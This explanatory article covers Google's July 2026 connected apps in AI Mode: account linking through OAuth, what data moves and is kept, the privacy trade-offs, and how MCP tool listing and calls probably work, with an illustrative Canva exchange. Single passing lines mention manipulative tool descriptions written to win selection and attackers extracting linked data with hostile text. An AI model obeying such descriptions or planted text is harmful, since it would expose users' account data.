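# Connected apps in Google's AI Mode: Instacart, Canva and YouTube Music

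## What Google launched in July 2026 and what came before it

AI Mode is the conversational part of Google Search, where one of Google's Gemini models answers questions and links to the web. On 16 July 2026, Google began letting people in the United States connect three services to it: Instacart (grocery delivery), Canva (online design) and YouTube Music (music streaming). A connected app is a service that a user links to AI Mode, or to Google's separate chatbot, the Gemini app, so that the service can carry out requests there. For example, someone who has linked Instacart can ask AI Mode for dinner ideas and have the ingredients added to a shopping cart.

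*Connect more of your apps to Search* (Mistry and Araújo, 2026), Google's announcement of the feature, gives one example for each app. A person planning a barbecue can add the ingredients to an Instacart cart from AI Mode, then check out on Instacart's app or website. A person working on a flyer can ask Canva for template options. A person throwing a party can put together a playlist in AI Mode, save it to YouTube Music and press play. In all three cases, AI Mode prepares something and then hands off to the app, where the user finishes.

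The launch covered only the US, in English. Google started the rollout that week, so some eligible users probably had to wait. Within those limits, availability varies by app, location, language and device, according to PPC Land (2026), citing Google's help article. Each app sets its own minimum age. In *Instacart integrates with AI Mode in Google Search*, Kundu wrote that the Instacart integration was available on web and mobile web to US users aged 18 and over. Kundu did not mention the Google app, which also gives access to AI Mode. Mistry and Araújo did not mention any paid subscription.

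Two of the three launch apps, Instacart and Canva, come from outside Google. Engadget's *Google AI Mode now integrates with Canva, YouTube Music and Instacart* (2026) notes that YouTube Music is Google's own, so the July launch gives only two examples of how Google deals with other companies on connected apps. Google said at the time that it was working with "a range of partners" on more apps, and in October 2026 it opened the Connected Apps Platform, a developer programme for submitting them.

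### How AI Mode works and how many people use it

For most of its history, Google Search has pointed people to pages. Marini (2025), in *A closer look inside AI Mode*, recalls the "10 blue links" of the early results page and the images, videos and maps that Google added over the years. Users still had to open the pages and compare them. AI Mode, which has its own tab next to Images and Videos, compares the pages for them and writes a single answer. Users can ask follow-up questions in the same session.

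The main technique is what Google calls query fan-out. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Mode*, gives Google's example of a user asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model turns this into several narrower questions about which herbicide to choose, how to remove weeds without chemicals and how to prevent them. Search runs them all at once, and its ranking systems fetch pages for each. The model then writes one answer from those pages, with links. Nick Fox, a Google senior vice president, has put the number of sub-queries per request at tens, hundreds or even thousands.

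When Google's systems have too little confidence in an answer, AI Mode shows a set of web links instead, according to Google's help page. Google also warns there that AI Mode can misinterpret web content or miss context.

Fan-out finds information, such as a risotto recipe, but it can't add rice to a shopping cart because that requires access to the user's account. Connected apps provide that access.

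The Gemini model behind AI Mode has changed several times. Rijo traces it from a custom version of Gemini 2.0 at AI Mode's launch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which became the default on 19 May 2026. People testing AI Mode in August thought most users were getting the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google's documentation doesn't list a default model, so outsiders can't easily tell which one handled grocery requests when the connected apps launched.

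AI Mode began on 5 March 2025 as an experiment in Labs, Google's testbed for new features, open only to US subscribers to Google One AI Premium, a paid plan. Google dropped the waiting list on 1 May. On 20 May, *AI in Search* (Reid, 2025) announced that AI Mode was opening to everyone in the US with no Labs sign-up, though the new tab took some weeks to appear. In October 2025 Google added more than 40 countries and territories, bringing the total to more than 200.

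On 19 May 2026, a year after AI Mode opened in the US, Mohan (2026) reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that it had more than a billion monthly active users worldwide. Later figures are no more precise. Pichai (2026) repeated the figure on 22 July in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and in October EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) still gave "more than 1 billion", which was Google's number for June.

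A monthly count includes anyone who used AI Mode even once that month. Rijo reports that AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users in February 2026, which suggests that many people use it only occasionally. But the daily figure is three months older than the monthly one, and Mohan says that queries had more than doubled every quarter, so the ratio of daily to monthly users may have changed by May.

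AI Mode's users also overlap with those of AI Overviews, the AI summaries on the ordinary results page, which had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June. A user can go straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode, and Pichai told investors in July that Google had recently combined the two into one experience. According to EconoTimes, Google has not disclosed how many people it counts as users of both.

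The Gemini app is a separate product from AI Mode, but their user counts are close enough to confuse. The app had 950 million monthly users in July 2026 and has since passed a billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, based on Alphabet's October results. None of these totals measures the audience for connected apps in AI Mode, which at launch was limited to AI Mode users in the US searching in English.

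Mohan found that the average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional one, and that over six months queries about planning had grown 80% faster than AI Mode queries overall. Google's examples of barbecues, flyers and parties fit this trend, since they all involve planning. But the 80% figure measures only relative growth, so planning may still be a small share of all AI Mode queries.

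### Earlier connections in the Gemini app and in Search

By July 2026 Google had been connecting its chatbot to other services for almost three years. Chrome Unboxed's *Google’s Bard AI just got access to your Gmail, Drive, and more* (2023) covered the feature in September 2023, when the chatbot was called Bard and the feature Bard Extensions. The first extensions were all for Google's own products, and HotHardware's *Google Integrates Bard AI Into Gmail, YouTube, Maps, And More Popular Apps* lists Gmail, Docs, Drive, Google Maps and YouTube.

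Google renamed Bard to Gemini. It also renamed Extensions to Apps, a change that Android Authority spotted in a test version of the Google app. The phrase "connected apps" appears in Google's *Release updates* (2025) for 13 March 2025. Outside services had joined by then or soon after. Android Authority mentions playing music on Spotify, and Google's help page for the Gemini app also lists GitHub and WhatsApp.

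Search initially took a different approach. In *AI in Search*, the May 2025 Google post that opened AI Mode to the US, Reid also announced that AI Mode would help with event tickets, restaurant reservations and local appointments. It would compare prices and availability across many sites and fill in the forms, and the user would complete the purchase on the site they preferred. Google named Ticketmaster, StubHub, Resy and Vagaro as partners. In November 2025, Google deployed agentic checkout, in which its software buys a product for the user, with retailers including Wayfair and Chewy. PPC Land distinguishes this from connected apps because agentic checkout completes the sale in place, while connected apps send the user to the partner.

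Reid promised one more thing in May 2025, that people would soon be able to connect Gmail to AI Mode. It took eight months. The feature arrived as part of Personal Intelligence, Google's opt-in use of a person's own Google data to tailor answers. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced it for the Gemini app on 14 January 2026, as a US beta that drew on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. (Google's release notes for the app log it under 20 January.)

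AI Mode followed on 22 January with Gmail and Photos, according to Bloomberg's *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Gains Personal Intelligence In AI Mode* (2026) describes an initial rollout in English to paying AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US. On 17 March, Google expanded Personal Intelligence across AI Mode in the US and began extending it to free users of the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome, according to its *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026).

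These connections mostly let AI Mode read information. For example, it could use a hotel confirmation in Gmail to shape an itinerary, but it did not change the booking. That began to change in the weeks before the July launch, when AI Mode gained Google Drive and Calendar, as Li reported in *Google AI Mode adds more Connected Apps, including YouTube Music*. With Calendar, it could add events as well as look them up.

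Google announced connections from the Gemini app to Canva, Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable at its annual I/O conference on 19 May 2026 (*The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*, 2026). They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which an AI system finds and uses the functions of an outside service. This rollout was also gradual. Google allowed a few weeks for the connections to reach all eligible users, offered OpenTable and Instacart in US English only, and named Zillow, Adobe and Box as future partners (*Release Notes*, 2026).

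On the same day Google introduced Gemini Spark, an agent that runs in the cloud and keeps working on a task after the user closes their laptop. Google planned to offer it first to testers and then, as a beta, to US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a plan that starts at $100 a month. In May the company wrote that Spark would be able to use Canva, OpenTable and Instacart "in the coming weeks". It announced those connections for Spark on 30 June in *Gemini Spark updates*, along with Dropbox and Zillow Rentals. So the Gemini app had the three connections first, Spark got them about six weeks later, and Search followed a little over two weeks after that. PPC Land's timeline differs from Google's posts and has Spark launching in May with the three apps already connected.

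### What was new in July

The July launch only added the same kind of connection to Search. The Gemini app could already use all three launch apps, and had added Canva and Instacart about eight weeks earlier. OpenTable, which had launched alongside those two in May, was not part of the Search launch.

Before this launch, AI Mode could add events to a linked Google Calendar. Instacart and Canva were the first connections of this kind that let it act in a user's account with another company.

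Engadget guesses that Google's motive is to fit AI services more naturally into people's days, without their having to think about opening the Gemini app. That seems plausible, since someone looking up a recipe is quite likely to be in Search already. Kundu makes much the same case from Instacart's side, describing AI Mode as a place for "getting groceries done without switching contexts" and the company's own app as the place for a full weekly shop. By then, Instacart had already built similar integrations for OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Gemini.

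Kundu says that people who linked Instacart to the Gemini app before July need to complete one more approval step to use it in AI Mode. Everyone else has to connect an account first.

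## How an account is linked and what data moves

Instacart and Canva have their own accounts and their own logins, so the user has to give Google permission to act there. Account linking is the step that does this. (YouTube Music already runs on a Google Account, so there is no second company to sign in to.)

Users don't have to link apps in advance. According to PPC Land, after AI Mode selects an app for a request, it offers a "Link" option if the user hasn't linked that app yet. Kundu suggests bringing up the option by asking for help ordering the groceries for a mushroom risotto on Instacart. The option appears only for apps whose developers have allowed Google's AI to work with them, according to Google's *Learn about linked apps*.

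### Linking, step by step

Google describes the usual sequence in its general guide to linking:

1. Google shows a screen explaining what it will be able to do once the link exists.
2. It sends the user to the other service's website, or to the service's app if they have it installed.
3. The user signs in there, if necessary, and agrees to share data with Google.
4. The service sends the user back to Google, which completes the link.

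Some services allow a shorter route that stays inside Google's product. The user lets the service see their basic Google profile, including their email address, and the service checks whether that address already has an account. The user then approves the link to that account or, if there isn't one, can create one with the same address. PPC Land writes that linking takes place inside AI Mode, which sounds like the shorter route, but Google says the process varies by app.

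The permission screen matters most for privacy. Google says users may be able to review which parts of their account Google can access, how much access it gets and what it will do on their behalf, depending on the service. Linking an account can let Google check what type of account someone has, find or edit their content (such as playlists) and look through their purchase history, which Google says helps it put the correct items in a cart.

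Google may not need purchase history from Instacart. Kundu says Instacart itself makes the product recommendations, using the household's shopping preferences and what local stores have. So Instacart could pick a family's usual milk without sending Google a list of past orders. Kundu doesn't say whether it sends one anyway.

### OAuth and the stored token

Linking relies on OAuth 2.0, which Google uses for account linking generally. This standard lets one service act in a person's account at another without having their password. To link Instacart, the user would sign in on Instacart's own page, so Google never receives the password. Instacart would then send the user's browser back to Google with a short-lived code.

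Google's servers send that code to Instacart's servers, which return two strings of characters called tokens. Google attaches the first, the access token, to each request it makes, and Instacart accepts it as proof that the user gave permission. When the access token expires, Google uses the second, the refresh token, to get a new one. Exchanging a code for the tokens keeps them both out of the browser, where other software could steal them more easily.

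Google's developer guide recommends this version of OAuth for services whose tokens are meant to expire. The guide covers services in general, so the details may differ for Instacart and Canva.

The user signs in once. Google stores the tokens and can access the same Instacart account later without asking for another login. The two companies may keep sharing data for as long as the link is active.

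The account is also linked to Google as a whole rather than to one product, and the developer guide requires services to tell users this. That probably explains why people who had already linked Instacart to the Gemini app need only one approval in AI Mode. Google already has permission to use the Instacart account, and the extra approval presumably extends that permission to Search, though Kundu doesn't say what the approval covers.

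### Unlinking and what each company keeps

To unlink an app, the user opens the linked apps page in their Google Account, selects the app and deletes the link. PPC Land, citing Google's help article on connected apps, reports that the button is labeled "Delete all". Google's general instructions list "Delete link" followed by "Confirm".

The two buttons may not do the same thing, because one app can have several kinds of link. A person might use their Google Account to sign in to Canva and also let Google's AI act in their Canva account. Deleting the second link leaves the first in place. An app may also have access to data in the person's Google Account, and they have to remove that access separately.

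After the user deletes the link, Google can no longer access their account on the app. Features that depend on the link stop working on every device signed in to that Google Account. The link isn't specific to AI Mode, so the Gemini app presumably loses access too.

Google says that unlinking an account has no effect on data the companies have already shared, and that the app may keep what it received. Anyone who wants the app to delete that data has to go to the app's own website.

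When the Search Services History setting is on, Google keeps its own record of a signed-in person's activity in Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* lists AI Mode's responses and "Data from apps you connect to Search services" as part of this record. Users who unlink an app have to delete this history separately.

After a user deletes a search from AI Mode's history, it can remain in My Activity, Google's wider activity log, for up to 24 hours, according to Google. If the search began in an AI Overview, a second entry stays in the Search history until the user deletes that too.

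### Personal Intelligence is a different feature

Google uses "connected apps" to mean both the July connections to Instacart, Canva and YouTube Music and a settings menu where people connect their Gmail or Google Wallet to Personal Intelligence. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Mode Now Connects To Your Apps*, Personal Intelligence brings a person's data into an answer, while the July connections send requests out to a service.

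A single request can both draw on Personal Intelligence and send data to a connected app. Engadget describes a Canva example in which AI Mode uses calendar information to design a suitable party flyer. The calendar entry comes in through Personal Intelligence, and at least some of it, such as the party's date, would have to go to Canva. Mistry and Araújo present this combination as a benefit because it makes responses more tailored.

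Google can also receive data from linked third-party services and use it to personalise Search, according to Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*.

Personal Intelligence in AI Mode can draw on past searches and Maps activity without any extra connection. The other sources arrived over the course of 2026:

| Source | When AI Mode could read it |
|---|---|
| Gmail and Google Photos | From 22 January, at first for paying US subscribers |
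| Google Calendar | By mid-July |
| Google Wallet | From 23 November, as a gradual rollout |
| Google Drive | Promised on 23 November for the "coming weeks"; one July report has it earlier |
| Chats in the Gemini app | Promised on 23 November for the "coming weeks" |

The disagreement about Drive began in the week of the July launch, when Li wrote that AI Mode had gained both Drive and Calendar "in recent weeks". Search Engine Journal mentioned only Calendar and dated its addition to the launch week. On 23 November, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) presented Drive as a new connection alongside Wallet and the Gemini app. Newsroom America's summary of Stein's post, *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026), reports that Wallet started that day and Drive was still to come. *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal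 Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) gives the same order.

Google's own announcement is the better evidence, so Drive probably wasn't generally available in AI Mode over the summer. Li may have seen a limited early release, or the wording of the permission may have caused the confusion. In April, Google was already asking users on its help page to approve access to Workspace, its office and email products, "starting with Gmail", with Calendar and Drive to follow. People could therefore have approved access to Drive months before AI Mode read anything in it.

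Someone who connects Gmail to improve AI Mode's answers also lets Google's other search services use it, including Maps, Shopping and the Discover news feed.

Wallet gives AI Mode access to a person's spending. Newsroom America reports that AI Mode can use it to suggest where to cut back or which credit card earns the most on a purchase. The access is read-only, so AI Mode can't move or invest money.

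### Training, human review and retention

Until 2026, a setting called Web & App Activity controlled whether Google saved a person's searches, and a separate one controlled personalisation. Google has been replacing them for its search services with Search Services History and Personalized Recommendations. 9to5Google's *Google rolling out new settings for Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* says the change should take weeks, while Google's help pages say it could take a few months. During the rollout, two users may see different menus.

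Google copies users' old choices to the new settings, according to its *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Someone who had both old settings on now has both new ones on without having chosen again.

The table below lists Google's rules for both features. "Unanswered" marks a point that Google's general help pages on linking, history and Personal Intelligence leave open. Google's separate help pages for grocery, design and media apps in AI Mode may be more specific.

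| | Connected apps (Instacart, Canva) | Personal Intelligence | Setting that controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Google receives | Possibly account type, content and purchase history. Unanswered: which of these Instacart and Canva send | Content from the sources the user connects | For apps, the linked apps page in the Google Account. For Google's own sources, Connected Apps under Search Personalization |
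| What the app receives | The request, plus limited Google Account data if the user consents. Unanswered: how much of the conversation goes with it | Unanswered: how much personal data AI Mode passes on when it uses that data to shape a request | For account data, the permission screen. Unanswered: whether users can limit what goes into a request |
| What may train Google's models | Prompts and answers. Unanswered: whether carts, past orders and designs count too | Prompts and answers, plus summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails, files and photos | Search Services History |
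| What human reviewers see | Some prompts and answers. Unanswered: whether they see carts, past orders and designs | Some prompts and answers, with summaries and excerpts. Photos themselves only in cases of abuse or harm, or when the user sends feedback | Search Services History. Unanswered: whether turning it off ends all review |
| How long the data lasts | Google keeps history until the user or auto-delete removes it, and training data for up to four years. Unanswered: how long the app keeps its copy | The same periods for history and training data | For history, auto-delete. Unanswered: whether deleting history also removes training data |

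Google says that it may use Search Services History to train its models, and that the history can include data from apps people "connect to Search services". Most of the uncertainty about connected apps comes from that quoted phrase. Read plainly, it covers Instacart and Canva, but Google uses nearly the same words for connecting Gmail and Photos, so it might mean only those. If it does cover Instacart, the data could be anything from a note that AI Mode filled a cart to the full list of items in it. Instacart's and Canva's privacy policies cover how those companies use the data.

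Google's help page for Personal Intelligence describes more training on email content than the launch announcement does. The January announcement, *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, says that AI Mode doesn't train directly on a person's Gmail inbox or Photos library, and that training is limited to information such as specific prompts and responses. The April help page repeats that Google doesn't train directly on the inbox, but adds that it does train on summaries and excerpts of emails that AI Mode uses in an answer. When an email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the email itself. Google advises people not to connect these apps if they contain confidential information that they wouldn't want used for training or seen by a reviewer.

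Before training or review, Google disconnects the data from the user's account and filters out identifying details, except when dealing with abuse or harm. It asks permission before sharing images, audio or video with outside reviewers to improve its models. It doesn't train generative models on Search Services History from accounts provided by a school or university.

Turning off Search Services History stops Google from training on future activity, unless the user sends feedback. Google can still use any older history that the user hasn't deleted. Personal Intelligence in AI Mode works only with history on, and Google's help pages don't describe a way to keep the feature while declining the training.

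Google doesn't say whether Instacart and Canva work in AI Mode with history off, only that some features may be less tailored or unavailable. According to Google, turning off the equivalent setting in the Gemini app, Keep Activity, disables connected apps on the web and on iPhones and leaves only a few basic ones on Android.

### The privacy objection

A household's groceries can reveal a pregnancy, a religious diet or an illness. Playlists give some idea of a person's tastes and moods, and a Canva flyer may advertise a business that hasn't opened yet. Different companies hold these records. Linking the apps could bring the records together in the same Google Account as the person's searches and, if they use Personal Intelligence, their email, photos and spending. For example, a search about symptoms followed by a sudden change of diet reveals more than either would alone.

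Google uses saved history to personalise ads if the user's settings allow it. Emails and photos also contain a lot of information about friends and relatives who never agreed to its use.

Fortune (2026) raised part of this concern when Personal Intelligence launched, warning that connected accounts could expose sensitive information such as personal details from email. Attackers may try to extract this data with hostile text, but the concern remains even if nobody attacks and every feature works as Google intends.

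Google replies that connecting apps is optional and that users can turn connections off at any time. It also says it removes identifying details before training and review. Stein's November post adds that AI Mode will soon have a "Personalization" icon showing what context it used for an answer, so that users can correct it.

The opt-in works well for people who never link an app or connect their Gmail. It works less well for those who do, because they can't agree to each use of their data separately. Connecting Gmail gives all of Google's search services access to it, and using Personal Intelligence means accepting training on some of the results. PPC Land says the option to unlink offsets the broader data access, but unlinking only stops new sharing. A user who changes their mind also has to delete their Search history and then ask the app to delete its copy of the data.

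Removing identifying details makes it harder for a reviewer to learn whose email they are reading, though Google claims only that its filters catch "a broad range" of these details and says it is still improving them. Removing them does not affect the combined profile in the user's own account, which has to stay attached to the person because Google uses it to tailor their results.

How much a link adds to that profile depends on what Google already has. Google's April help page says that Search may look at past purchases in Gmail, so linking Instacart may reveal little new about someone whose Instacart receipts already go to a connected Gmail account. Someone who keeps email and shopping away from Google has more privacy to lose, and would need to know whether Instacart sends past orders or only confirms what AI Mode has just put in the cart.

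## How AI Mode turns a request into an app's action

Once someone has linked an app, they can use it by typing or speaking an ordinary request into AI Mode's "Ask anything" bar. Google and reporters have described what the user sees next, but much of how the system carries out the request must be inferred, because Mistry and Araújo did not explain how AI Mode communicates with the apps.

### From request to handoff

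A request goes through roughly these stages:

1. The user asks for something. One sample prompt in Google's help article, PPC Land reports, starts with "Make me a grocery cart" and asks for healthy snacks and drinks for eight adults.
2. The Gemini model decides whether an app should handle the request.
3. AI Mode chooses the app, or lets the user choose.
4. The model works out the details that the app needs, and AI Mode may ask for any that are missing. Before filling an Instacart cart, it asks which store the user prefers, according to Android Central's *Instacart, YouTube Music join a Connected Apps expansion in Google's AI Mode*.
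5. AI Mode sends the request to the app. For a playlist, Li describes a status message, "Asking YouTube Music", that appears while AI Mode generates the answer.
6. The app replies, and AI Mode shows the result. For YouTube Music this is a card of songs with two buttons, "Add to library" and "Play".
7. The user finishes in the app. Checkout and order tracking happen in Instacart, playback in YouTube Music, and downloading or changing a design in Canva.

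Google has said little about how the model decides that a request needs an app. The sample prompts in its help article all tell AI Mode to make a cart, a playlist or a flyer. AI Mode could use the web alone to answer a question about which snacks are healthy. So it is probably more likely to use an app when told to make something than when asked a question.

Some tasks need both an answer from AI Mode and an action in an app. In Google's barbecue example, AI Mode helps with the grocery list before it adds the ingredients to the cart. The list probably comes from a web search, like any other AI Mode answer, with Instacart used only once there are items to add to the cart.

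The model can also get this decision wrong. In its guide for companies that build Canva into their own AI products, Canva warns that an assistant may send a design request to a similar tool instead, such as its built-in image generator. Someone who asks for a poster might then get a flat picture when they wanted a design they could edit. Canva's suggested fixes include adding "in Canva" to the request and having the assistant ask which service to use. The guide covers AI assistants in general, but adding "in Canva" should work in AI Mode too, since Google lets users name the app they want.

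### How AI Mode chooses between apps

A user who doesn't name an app can pick one from a list of available apps. For later requests, Google may default to the app the person last used for that kind of task, according to PPC Land's account of the help article. The user can override the default by naming another app that AI Mode supports.

In July this default had almost no effect, because AI Mode had only one app each for groceries, design and music. By late October it had two apps for fantasy football. *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) lists Yahoo Fantasy Football and Sleeper Fantasy Football alongside the three launch apps.

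PPC Land points out that the default favours whichever app a person connects first. Suppose a second grocery service joins AI Mode after someone has been using Instacart there for months. If they ask for taco ingredients without naming an app, AI Mode sends the request to Instacart because they used it last. Instacart remains the most recently used app, so it gets the next such request too. The new service gets no requests from them until they link an account and either name the service or pick it from the list.

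This advantage is easy to undo. The default is the last app used, so a single order through the new service would switch it. Google also plans to highlight new apps as they arrive, which should help people notice the alternative. But someone who is happy with Instacart has little reason to try it.

Design may be a better test of how strong this effect is than fantasy football, which won't show much because a person's league already runs on one service and the other can't manage it. Rao reports that Adobe, which already works in the Gemini app, is coming to Search soon. By the time it arrives, some people will have been using Canva in AI Mode for months, and their design requests may keep going to Canva unless they ask for Adobe.

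It is less clear what happens when a person has no history with any app. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google opens preview for third-party apps inside Search and Gemini* that Google's October announcement doesn't explain how Google decides which app handles a request. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Opens Connected Apps Preview For AI Mode & Gemini* that Google's policy bars misleading descriptions meant to get an app picked, which suggests that descriptions influence the choice.

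### The evidence that AI Mode uses MCP

Descriptions have this kind of influence in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI Mode probably uses to reach Instacart and Canva. Google had already used MCP to connect both to the Gemini app, according to Search Engine Journal. The Connected Apps Platform, which covers Search and the Gemini app, also requires MCP. Rijo quotes Google as telling developers to connect either a cloud-hosted MCP server or Android MCP, which works through an Android app.

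It would be odd for Google to build a separate system in July for two partners it already reached through MCP, and then require MCP for Search three months later. This evidence is circumstantial, and it is weaker for YouTube Music, because Google owns that service and could connect it to AI Mode without a public standard.

If AI Mode used MCP at launch, it probably used servers on the internet. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains that an Android app can act like an MCP server on the phone, but as of May 2026 Gemini's use of this was in a private preview with trusted testers. Instacart's integration also works on the web, which may not involve an Android phone.

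### How MCP works

Under MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, an app's maker runs a server that offers some of the app's functions to AI products. The model selects a function, and a client inside the AI product sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. If AI Mode uses MCP to reach Canva, Google runs the client and Canva runs the server.

The messages are in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data. Each request has an ID number, and the response repeats it so that the client can match the two.

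The current MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026, twelve days after the launch in AI Mode. It drops the handshake that began a connection between client and server in earlier versions, along with the session that followed (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so the server can handle it without relying on an earlier exchange. Any MCP connections that AI Mode had at launch would have started on an older version, but the basic steps of listing tools and calling them are the same.

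#### Listing the tools

A tool is one function that an app offers to an AI model, such as searching a catalogue or adding an item to a cart. The client asks for the available tools with a message called `tools/list`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out what the server returns for each one:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `name` | An identifier, which should be unique on that server and at most 128 characters long |
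| `title` | An optional name for display |
| `description` | An explanation of what the tool does, in ordinary language |
| `icons` | Optional images for display |
| `inputSchema` | The inputs the tool accepts, the type of each one and which ones it requires |
| `outputSchema` | Optionally, the structure of the data that the tool returns |
| `annotations` | Optional notes on how the tool behaves, which the client must not trust unless it trusts the server |

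The model chooses a tool by comparing the user's request with these entries, so the wording of a description can determine whether the model uses an app. This gives developers a reason to write manipulative descriptions.

MCP has no rule for choosing between two servers that offer similar tools, but it does cover tools with the same name. If two grocery services each have a tool called `search`, the client should tell them apart, for example by adding a label for each server. The company that runs the client decides how to choose between the services, as Google does with its last-used default.

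A client doesn't have to fetch the list of tools for every request. The server can specify how long the list stays valid (five minutes in the specification's example). It should also return the tools in the same order each time, which makes the list easier to store and reuse.

Google seems to keep its own copy of each app's list of tools. Rijo describes a picture of Google's developer console in which a sample ticketing app has "5 tools synced". A stored copy would explain how AI Mode can offer to link an app that the user has never connected, because the model could have information about what the app does before it has access to anyone's account.

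#### Calling a tool

To use a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments (its input values). The server can return text, images, audio or links, along with structured data that software can read reliably. If the tool has an output schema, the structured data must follow it. A client could use that data to find the song titles in a reply and lay them out in a card, although Google hasn't explained how AI Mode builds its cards.

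Sometimes the request leaves out information the tool needs. The model may find it earlier in the conversation or ask the user before making the call. The server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, with a short form for the client to show. The client then repeats the call under a new ID, attaching the user's answer and a string that the server sent with the form. The string lets the server resume the request without having stored anything. AI Mode's question about the preferred store could come from either the model or Instacart's server.

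A call can also fail. If the request is malformed or names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which the model probably can't fix. If the problem is with the values in the request, the server returns a tool result marked as an error, with an explanation for the model. In the specification's example, a travel tool rejects a past departure date and returns today's date, so the model can correct the date and try again.

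The server no longer keeps a session, so a task that takes several calls needs some other way to connect them. In the specification's shopping example, one tool creates a basket and returns an ID for it, and the model includes that ID whenever it calls another tool to add an item. The server stores the basket's contents under the ID. If the basket has expired, the server should return an error that says so, and the model can create a new one.

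#### Authorisation

MCP uses OAuth 2.1, according to Model Context Protocol. OAuth 2.1 is an update of the standard behind account linking. If AI Mode uses MCP, the client presumably sends the access token from account linking with each request, and the server checks what the token allows.

The server can also shorten the tool list to match the user's permissions. For example, someone who agreed only to let an assistant view their designs might get a list without editing tools. The specification advises servers to check on each call that the user has a right to the basket or design requested, so that knowing its ID isn't enough to open it.

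Canva requires AI products to register with it. Each person also signs in separately, so they can reach only their own designs. The designs that the assistant generates go into that person's Canva account.

#### The user's approval

MCP is designed for models to call tools on their own initiative, but the specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also recommends that clients indicate when a tool is running, ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show users the inputs before sending them. These are only recommendations, so a client can follow the standard without doing any of them.

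The "Asking YouTube Music" message shows that a tool is running. Li doesn't mention a preview of what AI Mode is about to send. A preview would be useful when Personal Intelligence is on, because the request might include calendar or email details that the user didn't type. The handoff gives the user control over payments.

### An illustration: the flyer for a vintage clothing sale

Another of Google's sample prompts asks for a flyer for a weekend pop-up sale of vintage clothes, with a retro, grainy look and neutral earth tones. The exchange below is an illustration of how an MCP client could handle this request with Canva's published tools, not a recording of AI Mode. The tool names and main result fields come from Canva's documentation, while the input names, IDs and text values are invented. The messages omit some routine fields, such as the protocol version.

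After choosing Canva, the model still has to choose the right tool. Canva's *MCP tools and rate limits* lists 46, including some for comments and folders, though Canva says elsewhere that the available actions vary between assistants. For a flyer, `generate-design`, `create-design`, `generate-image` and the tools for brand templates could all plausibly be suitable.

The best fit is `generate-design`, which produces several drafts from a written brief. In Canva's tests, a request to make an event poster should lead to this tool. The tool also fits Mistry and Araújo's description of Canva showing "template options". It is available on all Canva plans, whereas searching brand templates requires a paid plan.

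The client first asks for the tools. This is the reply, cut down to the two that matter here:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "generate-design",
        "description": "Make draft designs from a written brief.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "brief": { "type": "string" }
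          },
          "required": ["brief"]
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "create-design-from-candidate",
        "description": "Turn the draft the user picked into an editable design.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "job_id": { "type": "string" },
            "candidate_id": { "type": "string" }
          },
          "required": ["job_id", "candidate_id"]
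        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The model picks `generate-design` and writes the brief from the user's request. The client sends the call, with the user's access token attached separately:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "generate-design",
    "arguments": {
      "brief": "Flyer for a weekend pop-up selling vintage clothes. Retro and grainy, in neutral earth tones."
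    }
  }
}
```

Canva's server returns the drafts inside a "job", a record of the work it has done. In Canva's *generate-design*, the documentation for this tool, each draft has its own ID, a link and thumbnail images. The version below assumes that this data arrives as structured content:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "(the same data, as text)" }
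    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "job": {
        "id": "job-31",
        "status": "success",
        "result": {
          "generated_designs": [
            {
              "candidate_id": "draft-A",
              "url": "(link to draft A)",
              "thumbnails": [{ "url": "(image of draft A)" }]
            },
            {
              "candidate_id": "draft-B",
              "url": "(link to draft B)",
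              "thumbnails": [{ "url": "(image of draft B)" }]
            }
          ]
        }
      }
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

AI Mode could now show the two thumbnails in a card. Canva tells developers to let the user choose a draft and not to have the assistant pick one for them. Suppose the user asks for the second. The model has to work out that this means `draft-B` and combine it with the job's ID in another call:

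```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create-design-from-candidate",
    "arguments": {
      "job_id": "job-31",
      "candidate_id": "draft-B"
    }
  }
}
```

The server uses the two IDs, like the basket ID in the shopping example, to identify which earlier work the user means. The model has to copy them exactly. Canva lists made-up candidate IDs among the common mistakes assistants make.

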